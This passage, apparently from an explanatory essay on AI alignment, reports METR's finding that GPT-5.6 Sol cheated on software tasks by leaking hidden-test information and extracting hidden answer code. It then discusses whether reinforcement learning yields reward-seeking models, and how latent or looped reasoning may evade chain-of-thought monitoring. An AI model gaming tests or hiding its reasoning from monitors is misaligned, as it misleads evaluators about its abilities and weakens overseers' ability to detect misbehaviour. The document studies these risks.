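A capable model can also find loopholes by reasoning about its surroundings. In June 2026, METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses forbidden strategies. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected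 answer. With METR's standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested.

The model's cheating made its ability hard to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
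|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust and adds that prompt wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

GPT-5.6 Sol writes discrete tokens, but it still exploited these environments. The report covers its behavior during testing, so it doesn't show how training produced that behavior. Readable reasoning seems to have helped with oversight, however. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's misbehavior, and it credits OpenAI partly for not training against the chain of thought. Such training could have taught the model to hide its intentions.

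### Would a reward gradient make a model pursue reward?

So far, exploitation has meant that training raises a flawed score. A model could also come to represent the reward internally and act to get it. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning doesn't normally produce such a model. On his account, reward strengthens the computations that lead to rewarded actions. If people reward a robot for putting trash in a bin, it gets better at recognizing and moving trash. It has no reason to value the button that delivers the reward unless training has already rewarded it for acting on thoughts about reward.

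In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to model-free policy gradients such as PPO and REINFORCE. These methods raise or lower the probability of actions the agent has taken, so they don't directly reinforce an action it has never tried. Turner relies on this when he argues that a real agent won't explore every option, including the reward button. A pathwise gradient weakens that step of his argument because it can move a model toward an output it has never produced.

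Turner concedes that the choice of algorithm might affect whether an agent comes to value reward. He thinks it should not affect his other main claim, that reward shapes a model through local updates and doesn't describe what people want. That claim also applies to pathwise training, which makes local updates too.

Moving toward untried outputs is still different from pursuing reward. A generator trained with DRaFT doesn't receive a score when it makes a picture, and it doesn't need to estimate one internally. Likewise, ELF never takes the CFRL critic's prediction as input.

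Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Turner's essay that a model that understands the world well would score higher by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. He argued that gradient descent would therefore tend to favor the reward-seeking strategy over time. This argument depends on which strategy scores higher, so it applies to both estimators.

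A reply in the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes how plain REINFORCE could produce such a strategy. A network repeatedly chooses between two levers. Only one gives a reward, and which one occasionally changes. A simple network with no input learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after the change. A network with memory that receives its past rewards as input can learn to switch levers after about five failures, even when its parameters no longer change. REINFORCE has then trained a policy that tracks the reward and acts to get more of it.

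This suggests that whether a model can observe or predict its reward, and benefits from doing so, matters more than which estimator trained it. A pathwise gradient might help a model learn such a strategy faster, but the experiments compared here didn't test that. Du and colleagues' classifier could often tell from Huginn's latent thoughts whether an answer would be correct, although they hadn't trained Huginn on the classifier's gradient. Latent states can therefore contain information about likely success even when the model isn't using it to pursue success.

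To steer the generator after training, Liang and colleagues add their critic's gradient to its predicted motion at each step. The generator and critic together then do search for a higher predicted reward, whether or not the generator represents reward.

### Latent reasoning in deployed models

In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that, if true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (Slashdot, 2026), quoting TechCrunch, calls the technique "recurrent depth". Galetti (2026), in *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, says that Astra loops several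 times before each token, but this is an opinion column and a weak source for a technical detail.

If these accounts are right, Astra resembles the looped model Ouro, and gradients would still stop at each sampled token. This design would make the reasoning less readable, but it wouldn't by itself expose the evaluator's gradient or give the evaluator mixtures of tokens.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) provides more direct evidence about the trend. It studied how well models reason without a written chain of thought and how much they can control what they write in one. Better base models and some architecture changes improved reasoning without text, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase control over the text. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor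 through their written reasoning.

Part of this trend doesn't depend on a new architecture, because even models without loops do some reasoning inside the network. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) found that the length of task frontier models can complete without written reasoning has doubled roughly every year.

There seems to be no public evidence that any company trains a deployed frontier language model by differentiating an evaluator or a critic. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* supports a proposal that companies disclose how much latent reasoning their architectures allow, using a proxy for how many consecutive steps a model can compute without writing anything down. This disclosure would help outsiders judge how much reasoning they can't read. They couldn't learn from it how the reward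 reaches the parameters, because a looped model has the same depth whichever estimator trained it.
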